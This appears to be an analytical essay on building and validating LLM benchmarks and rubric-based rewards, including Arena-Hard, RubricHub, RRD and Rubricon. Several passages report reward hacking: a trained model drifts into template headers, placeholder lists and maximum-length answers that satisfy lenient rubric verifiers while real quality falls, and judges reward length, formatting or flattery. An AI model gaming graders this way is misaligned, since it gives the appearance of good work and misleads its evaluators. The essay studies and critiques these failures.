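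The physics questions were worse. After the expert re-grading in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%. Most of the errors the experts identified were in the benchmark rather than in the models' answers. An audit that looks mainly at answers marked wrong will miss questions where a model matched an incorrect answer key, so corrected scores of this kind may be somewhat too high, but this is unlikely to account for a rise of about 30 points.

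The uncorrected exam is still in use. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard with 55.5%, and the top entry on the Scale Labs leaderboard has 54.8%. On September 17, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that it keeps correcting with help from outside experts. Researchers are meant to switch to it once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. Because this selects for difficulty again, as the original exam did, the replacements need especially careful checking.

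### Difficulty and discrimination

A question's difficulty is the share of models that fail it. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam selected questions for difficulty rather than discrimination, and a question that every model fails does not distinguish between those models at the time of selection.

The organisers correctly expected better models to change this soon. Scores on the Scale Labs leaderboard now range from 2.7% to 54.8%. A sound but very hard question starts to discriminate once the first models can solve it. A question with a wrong answer key usually never does, though it can rank a weak model above stronger ones if the weak model happens to make the same mistake as the contributor.

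As models improve, faulty questions therefore make up a growing share of the ones they fail. In the invented example, a third of the kept questions are faulty. If a later model solves 70% of the sound questions and matches the wrong key on 5% of the faulty ones, about 61% of its failures come from faulty questions. Someone who studied those failures to learn what AI can't do would mostly be studying errors in the key.

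Masters treated extreme discrimination in an exam question as a possible sign of a flaw, and a question that every model fails deserves the same suspicion. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors tested each question on five models and could keep it if no more than three answered correctly. They also had to write out a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake, and many changed their questions or answers after reading the models' replies. At the end, contributors rechecked all of their own questions that no model had solved. Someone rechecking their own question may repeat the same mistake, so an independent reviewer would be a stronger safeguard.

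Models' confidence can also help identify wrong answer keys. GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected. The model had often been sure of answers that counted as wrong under the old keys. When strong models confidently give the same "wrong" answer, the key is worth checking first.

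Selecting questions for discrimination would have removed many of these faults automatically, since a question that every model fails because its answer key is wrong doesn't separate the models. But it doesn't help when strong models differ from weak ones for an irrelevant reason, as happened with Arena-Hard.

### How BenchBuilder made Arena-Hard

Li and colleagues wanted a benchmark of open-ended requests that they could renew without paying experts. Their program, BenchBuilder, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.

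GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. BenchBuilder dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. It picked 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. Scoring the whole collection cost about $500.

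BenchBuilder scores prompts on seven qualities that Li and colleagues expected to make a prompt demanding. It doesn't measure how well each prompt separates models. To check the qualities, they sampled 50 prompts at each score and compared answers from a stronger and a weaker model, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The stronger model won more often on prompts with higher scores. A developer can inspect and dispute the seven qualities, which would be harder to do with a prompt selected only for its statistics.

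Selecting for these qualities still narrows what the benchmark covers. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, and "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. A tenant's request for a short email about a broken boiler would probably score low too, since it needs little creativity or specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their list may favour technical subjects. In a test of everyday usefulness, this narrower coverage would be construct underrepresentation.

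### Separating models and ranking them correctly

Arena-Hard has no answer key, so a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314, and rates which is better on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. With 500 prompts, that makes 1,000 judgements per model. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for analysing paired contests, converts these judgements into a score. Li and colleagues randomly resampled the judgements 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for each score.

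Their measure of discrimination for a whole benchmark is

separability = pairs of models whose confidence intervals don't overlap / all pairs of models

In a test of 20 models, which form 190 pairs, Arena-Hard separated 166 pairs (87.4%). MT-Bench, an older set of open-ended questions, separated 43 (22.6%).

Separability doesn't depend on which model scores higher, so a benchmark that scored answers by their number of commas might separate models extremely well. Li and colleagues therefore also compared each benchmark's ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The table gives some of their results, including those from a second test that applied BenchBuilder to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

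| Benchmark | Separability | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 0.899 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 87.4% | 0.932 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus as judge | 83.7% | 0.770 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 70B as judge | 81.6% | 0.705 |
| WildChat, 250 prompts chosen by BenchBuilder | 86.7% | 0.915 |
| WildChat, 250 random prompts | 75.6% | 0.455 |

The random WildChat prompts separated three quarters of the model pairs with confidence, but their ranking agreed poorly with people's. MT-Bench ranked the models much as people did but seldom separated two models with confidence. Changing Arena-Hard's judge from GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 3 70B lowered separability by only six points but made the ranking much worse. A developer who looked only at separability would have thought these benchmarks much closer in quality than they were.

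Li and colleagues combine the two concerns in a measure called agreement with confidence. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate the models in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate them. Arena-Hard's published figure is 90.9%. An average over all 190 pairs couldn't exceed the benchmark's separability of 87.4%, so the published figure probably leaves out some pairs. That makes it less strict than the definition suggests, but it is still far higher than MT-Bench's 26.6%.

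The human ranking is itself a proxy for quality. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they prefer, and many can't check a proof or run a long program. If voters and the judge both favor answers with the same irrelevant feature, a high correlation between their rankings won't reveal this bias.

### Answers that win on style

Length and formatting were the obvious suspects. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in different styles and scored each version on Arena-Hard. They then scored the versions again with *style control*, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

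log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The style term covers an answer's length and its use of headers, bold text and lists. The fitted weight γ measures how much the judge rewards these features, so the strengths are adjusted for them.

| Instruction to the model | Ordinary score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
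| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use Markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid Markdown formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking the same model for more detail raised its ordinary score by nine points. Style control removed the whole gain, and the version without the request then scored higher. Style control barely reduced discrimination, with separability falling from 87.4% to 86.8%, a loss of one pair in 190. A developer who tracked only separability would therefore have missed the effect of style on scores.

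Li and colleagues found 98.6% agreement with confidence when they controlled for style in both the benchmark and the human votes on hard prompts, and 94.4% when they adjusted only the votes. The benchmark's best-known figure, 98.6%, therefore describes agreement after adjusting for style, not agreement with people's raw preferences.

Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the style-controlled scores through length or Markdown, but a confident tone or flattery could still win votes, since the style term doesn't measure either. Style control can also remove credit for real quality. A longer answer sometimes wins because it covers something the shorter one missed, and a regression on length can't fully separate the effect of that content from the effect of length.

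All these figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. The original version probably separates current models less well, because they would beat GPT-4-0314 on nearly every prompt and so all score near the top of the scale. Researchers still used Arena-Hard later, reporting scores for models trained with rubric rewards, including OpenRubrics and ReVeR.

### Searching for questions by stated objectives

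In *AutoBencher* (2024), a developer specifies objectives for a set of questions, and a program searches for sets that score well on them. For tests of ability, the objectives include difficulty, separation between models, and novelty, which means ranking models differently from existing benchmarks. The resulting sets were 22% more difficult than human-made ones, and their rankings correlated 27% less with those of existing benchmarks. The average accuracy gap between models grew by only 1%, so greater difficulty again brought little extra discrimination.

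Wrong answer keys would also make a question set look difficult, and they could make its model rankings look novel by scrambling them. High scores for difficulty and novelty can therefore come from a real weakness in the models or from a batch of bad questions. To tell the difference, *AutoBencher* had people check whether the answers were correct and the subjects worth testing.

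## RubricHub: making criteria harder until good answers differ

A rubric with easy criteria can't separate good answers, just as a benchmark with easy questions can't separate strong models. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding stricter criteria until good answers get different scores. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, published the method in January 2026, along with about 110,000 rubrics for questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat.

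### The argument from saturation

A criterion that every answer meets provides no training signal, and the number of such criteria grows as a model improves. *RARE* (2026) reports this pattern in a model trained to write scripts. The share of initial criteria on which all eight scripts in a group had received full credit at least once rose faster late in training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had already given a theoretical reason to care most about the best answers. In the standard account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. Suppose the original model's rewards range evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The top tenth of its answers then makes up

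(e¹⁰ − e⁹) / (e¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 63%

of what the trained model writes, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%. A rubric that misjudges the bottom half does little harm, but one that can't rank the top tenth gives poor guidance on most of the answers that matter.

Generic rubrics do seem to fail on stronger answers. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompt alone, the rubrics agreed with a judge's preference on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. After GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing four pairs of very good answers, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose to 49.2%. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so some of that gain may reflect preferences specific to that model.

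The argument still has a gap, because tied answers may be equally good. Chen and colleagues skip prompts whose answers are very similar, but RubricHub always looks for a difference.

### Writing and merging the rubrics

In the first stage, a model writes 3 to 25 criteria for a question, using a reference answer and a list of principles. The reference answer keeps the criteria from becoming generic. According to the principles, the criteria should cover explicit and implicit requirements, and each should test one thing and refer to something observable in the answer. The rubric should also distinguish better answers from worse ones and stronger models from weaker ones, a principle that the list in *Rubrics as Rewards* did not include.

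This stage can already produce over-constrained criteria. The prompt describes the reference answer as context, not content to copy, but if that answer contains formatting patterns or safety notes that the question didn't ask for, the prompt instructs the model to write criteria enforcing them. One model's habit of using headings, for example, can become a requirement for every model's answers.

In the second stage, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, contribute rubrics, and a model merges them. Li and colleagues intend this as a safeguard against a single model's blind spots and preferences, which they warn can produce narrow standards that fail valid answers presented differently.

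Merging helps when one model has missed something, but much less when one model's rubric requires too much, because the merged rubric will usually keep the excess requirement. The prompt includes a check that each criterion is relevant to the request. But it allows two criteria to be combined only if they mean exactly the same thing, and it requires both to be kept if one implies a particular method and the other doesn't. For example, if one rubric requires a correct proof and another requires a proof by induction, the merged rubric contains both criteria, so a correct direct proof loses points that it would have kept under the first rubric alone. Dropping requirements that only one model includes would be a stronger safeguard, although it would also lose good criteria that only one model noticed.

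### How the hardening prompt works

Li and colleagues call the third stage "difficulty evolution". It starts from two answers that scored high on the earlier rubrics. A model reads the request, the merged rubric and both answers, and writes additional criteria. Its instructions include "Do not add easy criteria that both responses satisfy" and a request to turn general checks into strict constraints. Ideally, the better answer passes each new criterion and the worse one fails.

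RubricHub adds the new criteria to the old ones rather than replacing them, so in the landlord example the boiler's failure and its date would stay in the rubric even though every good email mentions them. This largely avoids the construct underrepresentation that comes from keeping only discriminating criteria, and the greater risk is construct-irrelevant variance.

The prompt doesn't require new criteria to follow from the request. It also doesn't indicate which answer is better, which leaves that judgment to the model, and it has no instructions for two equally good answers. The new criteria must be objective and separate the two answers, and a criterion based on a formatting difference easily meets both conditions. One of the prompt's examples of a concrete check is whether an answer follows a given format exactly.

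The earlier method of Zhang and colleagues also compared the two top-scoring answers, but it let the model loosen existing criteria. In the health domain, 5.6% of its changes made a criterion accept more approaches. The method could also make a rubric harder. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. A doctor could justify that criterion by the patient's needs, whether or not the user had asked about imaging.

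### The coding example

In Li and colleagues' example of hardening, the generic criterion requires code to be correct, while the strict version requires it to handle an edge case with O(n) complexity, meaning its running time grows in proportion to the size of the input.

Suppose a user wants a program that finds duplicate names in a list of 200 guests. One answer remembers each name as it reads the list, which takes O(n) time. Another sorts the list and compares neighbouring names, which takes O(n log n) time. Both finish before the user notices any delay, but the second fails the strict criterion.

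The O(n) requirement would be fair if the user had asked for the fastest possible method or had an enormous list. Otherwise it is an over-constraint. Correct code has to handle edge cases, such as an empty list, in any case. The strict criterion combines the two demands, despite the principle of testing one thing at a time, so an answer that handles every edge case but takes n log n time gets no credit for handling them. No answer could pass for some tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, which generally takes more than O(n) steps.

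### Strict criteria in the published rubrics

The paper includes one sample rubric from each of the five domains. In the instruction-following sample, the user had asked for the strict constraints, such as avoiding commas. The other four contain demands the user never made.

| Request | Strict criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Why does my foot turn red after ankle surgery? | Uses the exact phrase "dependent rubor" and defines it | 10 of 228 |
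| Suggest a list of activities for a course | Has exactly seven activities | 10 of 197 |
| Find the length BZ in a triangle | Ends with a line starting "Answer:" | 10 of 110 |
| How many outcomes are there when flipping two cards? | Shows the multiplication as a LaTeX display equation | 10 of 124 |

The samples don't show which stage produced each criterion. The strictest criteria mostly come at the end of the lists, where additions from the third stage would naturally go. In the ankle rubric, the last five criteria require two exact technical terms, a disclaimer containing a specified sentence, a numbered list with bold headings, and a section called "What to Expect Next". A clear and complete answer in plain language could meet the other 25 criteria but score only 186/228, or 0.82.

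The ankle rubric is also repetitive. Four of its 30 criteria, worth 17% of the points, are about gravity making blood pool in the foot. Such repetition is likely because the rule for combining criteria is strict.

In the triangle rubric, strict criteria can put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. The sides are AB = 10, BC = 9 and AC = 7, and Z is the point where the inscribed circle touches AB. A short solution that used the standard formula BZ = (AB + BC − AC)/2 = 6 would lose 14 points on the first 13 criteria for not naming the unknown segments and not writing an equation for each side. A longer solution that set up those equations but made an arithmetic slip and arrived at 5 would lose 24 points for the slip and the wrong result. The last three criteria require the "Answer:" line, numbered steps and consistent symbols for the segments. If the longer solution met all three, the short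 one met none, and a verifier accepted everything else, the longer solution would score higher.

| Criteria used | Short, correct solution | Long, wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 | 71/85 = 0.84 | 61/85 = 0.72 |
| All 16 | 71/110 = 0.65 | 86/110 = 0.78 |

A strict criterion can do harm in training even if its weight is small. Li and colleagues use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group solve the triangle and meet every other criterion, but only four end with the required line. Those four score 1 and the rest score 0.91, but the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the rest had scored 0. The strict criterion has its greatest effect when the answers are otherwise equally good, which is the situation the third stage was designed for.

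Other methods that reward separation produce similar criteria. *EvoLM* (2026) rewarded a rubric writer for widening the gap between its rubric's scores for a preferred answer and a rejected one. The share of criteria that impose a constraint rose from 7.7% to 20.3%, and the share containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Some of this was an improvement, since bare labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3% and small verifiers apply concrete criteria more reliably.

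Criteria can be specific without being arbitrary. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that human-written criteria tailored to a question identified the better of two answers more accurately than coarser human-written criteria. The writers of the tailored criteria could derive the details from the question rather than from a difference between two answers.

### What the spread of scores shows

Larger models score higher than smaller ones on RubricHub's rubrics, and even the large Qwen3-235B averages only about 0.6. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the rubrics discriminate well and leave room for better models to score higher.

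The scores do show separation and headroom, but part of the headroom may come from arbitrary criteria. If such criteria carry 20% of the weight and a model meets none of them, a score of 0.6 means it earned three quarters of the remaining points. Larger models may score higher because they write better answers, but also because they write more like the leading models that produced the criteria.

Li and colleagues also compared human and model verdicts on 940 criteria. Cohen's kappa with the human graders was 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.74 to 0.80 for models with 30 billion or more. The larger models can evidently apply the criteria much as people do, but the graders didn't judge whether the criteria were reasonable.

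### What the training results show

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in two steps. First, they had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each of many prompts, kept the best answer if its rubric score passed 0.6, and fine-tuned the model on 30,000 such examples. Then they trained it further, using the rubric scores as rewards. The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, compared with a GPT-5 score of 67.2 that they took from published results. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with an answer key, the trained model scored 58.5, far below GPT-5's 85.7.

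The HealthBench result is good evidence that many of the criteria are sound, because a model trained mainly on arbitrary demands probably would not have improved so much on physicians' criteria. But physicians' rubrics are unlikely to penalize unnecessary technical terms or extra headings, so a model can learn these habits from the training rubrics and still score very well on HealthBench.

One comparison uses the same questions as the earlier *Rubrics as Rewards* data and changes only the rubrics. Training on the original rubrics gave a score of 47.7 on HealthBench, and training on rubrics from RubricHub's method gave 62.1. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score rose from 76.7 to 82.5. Training on the new rubrics clearly produced a better model, but newer and stronger models wrote those rubrics, which may explain some of the gain.

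The team's ablation, which adds one stage at a time, suggests that this difference matters a lot. The scores come from training with rubric rewards alone, without the fine-tuning step. LLMEval-Med is a second medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with a simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| + reference answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + merging of several models' rubrics | 65.0 | 75.6 |
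| + difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

GPT-5.1 with a simple prompt already reached 60.9, far above the 47.7 from the older rubrics, though the two experiments used different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The stronger rubric writer still probably accounts for much of the gain from 47.7 to 62.1, because all three stages together added only 5.3 points in the ablation.

Difficulty evolution added 1.2 points on HealthBench, the same as merging, and 3.9 on LLMEval-Med. The larger gain is uncertain because Li and colleagues report two LLMEval-Med scores for their standard rubrics. The ablation gives 79.5, but a separate comparison of rubrics with and without penalties gives 75.3, even though the HealthBench score is 66.2 in both. If 75.3 is correct, difficulty evolution brought no gain on LLMEval-Med. Difficulty evolution also lengthens the rubric, and the ablation has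 no control that adds the same number of ordinary criteria, so even a real gain might not come from stricter criteria.

A direct test would check individual criteria against good answers that take a different approach. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) moves toward this by comparing rubrics on synthetic answer pairs and using alternative answers to discourage unnecessary criteria. The comparison relies on a model that may misjudge complex code, so it might not settle a case like the O(n) criterion.

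### How long the headroom lasts

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Between steps 400 and 600, the model earned on average 98.0% of the available reward in medicine and 94.8% in science, so it had little left to gain by this verifier's scoring.

The team also tested the model every 20 steps on other questions that had their own rubrics, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. On HealthBench-Hard, the score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. On ResearchQA, it peaked at 67.5% and had dropped to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

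These results don't show that the hardened criteria caused the decline. Yang and colleagues mainly blame generic criteria that recur across prompts, such as requiring a well-organised answer, which a model can satisfy with a template. GPT-4o-mini was also a lenient verifier. Li and colleagues used the stronger gpt-oss-120B and report a steady rise on HealthBench. But some of RubricHub's strict criteria reward templates too. Its rubric for a simple question about rolling one die requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings.

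Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring about half of the criteria, chosen at random, at each training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. This raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. Leaving out near-duplicate criteria as a group added another 0.8 and 1.5 points, which suggests that the repetition in RubricHub's rubrics does some harm.

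## Rubricon: keeping criteria that a strong model passes and a weak one fails

RubricHub has a model find criteria that separate two good answers. A more direct method is to collect answers from a strong and a weak model and count how often each model's answers meet a criterion. Researchers at Meta used this comparison in February 2026 to discard suspect criteria. In October 2026 Handshake AI published Rubricon, a rubric generator that also uses the comparison to choose between whole rubrics.

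### Splitting criteria that several answers meet

Meta developed Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) because simple rubrics can perform badly. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Without a rubric, GPT-4o chose the better answer in 55.6% of pairs. With a rubric it had written from the question alone, it did so in only 42.9%. Some of those errors may be ties, which generic criteria often produce between good answers.

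The rubric writer did much better with eight sample answers to read, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rubrics then picked the better answer in 66.8% of pairs, and RRD raised that to 73.3%.

RRD starts from a rubric of this kind. If more than two of the eight sample answers meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad and has the model write two narrower ones. One filter then drops criteria that favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over those from GPT-4o. Another drops criteria that largely repeat or contradict existing ones. The cycle continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The rubric writer's instructions include a rule of thumb that a model should fail half the items, which resembles Gulliksen's advice to prefer questions that half the examinees get right.

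Shen and colleagues justify the filters with an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the wrong answer. In the simplest case, a rubric has m criteria of equal weight. Each favours the better answer by the same average margin μ, each verdict has noise with standard deviation σ, and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. Then

chance of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

If ρ is 0, every extra criterion lowers the limit. If ρ is 0.2, twenty criteria are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2 independent ones, and the equivalent number stays below five however many are added. The derivation also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average. RRD can't check this without knowing which answer is better, so it checks whether the criterion favours the stronger model.

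The last step reduces the weight of correlated criteria by making the weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose criteria A and B correlate 0.8 with each other, C is unrelated to both, and all three have a variance of 1. A and B then get a weight of about 0.75 each and C gets 1, so the joint share of A and B falls from 67% under equal weights to 60%. This is a mild correction for two criteria that nearly duplicate each other. It also ignores why criteria correlate. A and B may agree because both track quality, while C may be an irrelevant demand that keeps its full weight because it correlates with nothing.

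On JudgeBench, accuracy was 73.3% with these weights, 72.4% with model-assigned weights and 70.0% with equal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit. Replacing model-assigned weights with RRD's lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 points with another.

The choice of sample answers mattered far more. RRD scored 72.4% with answers from Gemini alone, 62.3% with answers from GPT-4o alone, and only 60.3% with a mix of answers from GPT-4o and the weak Llama model. JudgeBench questions have right answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much better than GPT-4o at finding them. Much of RRD's gain may therefore come from information in Gemini's solutions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, much of the gain similarly seemed to come from the reference answer.

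RRD also did less well when Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Support Vector Rubrics*. They used gpt-oss-120B as the judge on RubricBench, a set of answer pairs with human preference labels. RRD scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the request alone. It was better on chat requests (65.3% against 54.7%) and worse on code (53.8% against 59.0%). Sun and colleagues point out that RRD's rubrics inherit the gaps and biases of the models that supply the sample answers.

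### A short email with thirty criteria

Shen and colleagues print several rubrics before and after refinement. In one case, a user asks for an email that sells website speed optimisation to owners of online shops, and wants it to be as short as possible and to focus on the money the customer will make. The initial rubric has seven sensible criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30, including requirements for an analogy, a case study, a reference to a well-known company, an explanation of the technical methods, a free audit, and a metaphor or story. Two criteria concern search rankings. It drops the word limit, and the one criterion that still mentions brevity asks for a message that is "succinct yet informative". A three-sentence email that did what the user asked would fail most of these criteria.

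RRD can add such demands even to a trivial question. One prompt asks how many apples are left today if there are 10 today and someone ate one yesterday. RRD added two criteria to the original six, and both require narrative or imaginative elements. With equal weights, a correct answer with a plain explanation would score 6/8.

Splitting can also remove requirements that belonged in the rubric. For the request "Write me an essay about monkeys", the initial criteria require an introduction, a body and a conclusion, written as continuous prose. None of the 33 final criteria requires any of this. They cover monkeys in folklore, metaphors for existential themes, and the role of monkeys in music and dance, so a bulleted list of facts could score well. Unlike RubricHub's additions, RRD's splitting can therefore cause construct underrepresentation as well as construct-irrelevant variance.

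The filter based on model strength offers little protection here. It removes a criterion if the weak model does better on it, but GPT-4o probably uses metaphors at least as readily as Llama 3 8B. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that too much splitting can produce criteria that track stylistic quirks of the sample answers. They rely on the check for repetition and the limit of 15 rejections to prevent this, but neither was enough in these examples.

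### The strong–weak edge

Rubricon turns the comparison of models into a number for every criterion. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, define the strong–weak edge of a criterion c as

e(c) = (1/|Yₛ|) Σ v̄(c, y) − (1/|Y_w|) Σ v̄(c, y)

The first sum runs over Yₛ, the strong model's answers, and the second over Y_w, the weak model's answers. |Yₛ| and |Y_w| are the numbers of answers in each set, and v̄(c, y) is the share of verifier runs in which answer y passes the criterion. The edge is the discrimination index D applied to two models. In the experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote five strong answers to each request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote three weak ones, and GPT-5 mini checked every answer three times against every criterion.

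Suppose four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak answers pass a criterion, with the same verdict in all three runs. Then

e = 4/5 − 1/3 = 0.80 − 0.33 ≈ 0.47

This apparently clear separation comes from only eight answers. If one more of the weak model's answers had passed, the edge would have been 0.13. Treating the answers as random samples from each model gives a standard error of about 0.33. Running the verifier three times reduces the effect of inconsistent verdicts, but it doesn't make the eight answers more representative.

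### Choosing a draft and adding to it

Rubricon first has GPT-5.1 independently write five draft rubrics from the request, the strong answers and any expert material that comes with the task. It then keeps the draft with the highest average edge across its criteria. This average penalises a draft for including criteria that every answer meets. For example, a draft with five criteria of edge 0.5 averages 0.5. Adding five criteria that every answer meets lowers the average to 0.25, so the longer draft loses to the shorter one, even if the added criteria cover the most important part of the request.

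Rubricon adds criteria to the chosen draft in four steps:

1. *Gap fill* takes criteria from the four rejected drafts if they test something that the current rubric misses.
2. *Prompt coverage* breaks the request into separate requirements and writes criteria for any that the rubric doesn't fully check.
3. *Negative probing* has a model write the worst plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A reviewer model, which sees the request and the answer but not the rubric, lists the answer's faults, and another call turns them into criteria.
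4. *Completeness probing* has a model write an answer that is meant to be good and meet every criterion. A reviewer then lists what is still missing, and these omissions become criteria.

Training tends to produce poor responses that still pass the rubric, and negative probing produces them in advance. In the landlord example, a model asked for the worst email that passes the statute-only rubric could easily cite the law and leave out the boiler. A reviewer who saw only the tenant's request would notice the omission.

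### Pruning

In the last stage, Rubricon removes every criterion with an edge below −0.10. It also removes criteria that a model flags as shallow, meaning a weak or evasive answer could pass them. The model looks for criteria that only forbid something, reward hedging, or require an answer only to announce a method, not to carry it out. Each round consists of adding and pruning criteria, and the main results use rubrics from after two rounds.

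A criterion that all eight answers pass has an edge of exactly 0, and its fate depends on the stage at which it appears.

| Stage | What happens to a criterion that every answer passes |
|---|---|
| Choosing a draft | It pulls the draft's average towards 0, but stays in the rubric if that draft wins |
| Gap fill | Rubricon ignores it if every answer passed in every verifier run |
| Prompt coverage | The model can add it, but has instructions to skip requirements that any plausible answer would meet |
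| Negative and completeness probing | The model can add it, because these steps don't use pass rates |
| Pruning | It survives the edge rule, since 0 is above −0.10, but the check for shallow criteria can remove it |

Rubricon is therefore less likely to discard such criteria than a rule that keeps only discriminating ones. It would keep the boiler criterion if that criterion was in the winning draft and the check for shallowness didn't remove it.

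Rubricon is more likely to remove a criterion that *almost* every answer passes. If all three weak answers meet it and one of the five strong answers doesn't, the edge is 4/5 − 1 = −0.20, and Rubricon removes the criterion. Suppose both models meet an essential requirement 90% of the time and the verifier makes no mistakes. The edge then falls below −0.10 by chance in about 30% of cases. Even if the strong model meets the requirement 95% of the time and the weak model 80%, Rubricon removes the criterion in about 12% of cases. Yet a rubric should check requirements that a strong model occasionally misses. The second round doesn't help much because Rubricon reuses the same eight answers, so a similarly worded criterion would probably fail again. More answers from each model would reduce the problem, as would a rule that accounts for uncertainty in the edge.

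### Agreement with expert rubrics

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics on new answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some were newer than the model that wrote the rubrics, which matters because a rubric should still work when better models arrive. On four benchmarks that have expert rubrics, the team ranked the eight answers to each task by the generated rubric and by the expert rubric, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. Among the alternative methods, RRD, which also used GPT-5.1 to write its rubrics, did best on average.

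| Benchmark | Tasks | RRD | Rubricon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (finance, consulting, physics) | 28 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| ACE (everyday consumer questions) | 80 | 0.316 | 0.385 |
| PRBench (finance, law) | 656 | 0.497 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench (health) | 1,704 | 0.365 | 0.388 |
| Average of the four | | 0.393 | 0.428 |

Rubricon came first on all four, but its lead is small. The average gives the 28 ProfBench tasks as much weight as the 1,704 HealthBench tasks, and the ProfBench figures have standard errors of about 0.08 because there are so few tasks. Weighting every task equally would reduce the overall lead from 0.035 to about 0.02. A correlation of 0.43 also leaves substantial disagreement with the experts about which answers are better.

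The fifth benchmark was RubricBench, where the team compared scores with human preferences and left out pairs whose scores differed by 0.10 or less. Rubricon's preference accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 59.3% for a coding agent that could build its rubric in any way, 58.7% for RRD and 57.5% for OpenRubrics, a trained rubric generator. The standard errors were nearly two points, so these results don't show which method is best.

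### What each step contributes

The team also measured the average correlation on the four expert-rubric benchmarks after every step.

| Rubric | Average correlation | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five drafts | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Draft with the highest average edge | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After gap fill | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| After prompt coverage | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
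| After completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Choosing the most discriminating draft raised the correlation by 0.005. Negative probing, which looks for faults that the rubric would miss and doesn't use the edge, raised it by 0.026, about five times as much.

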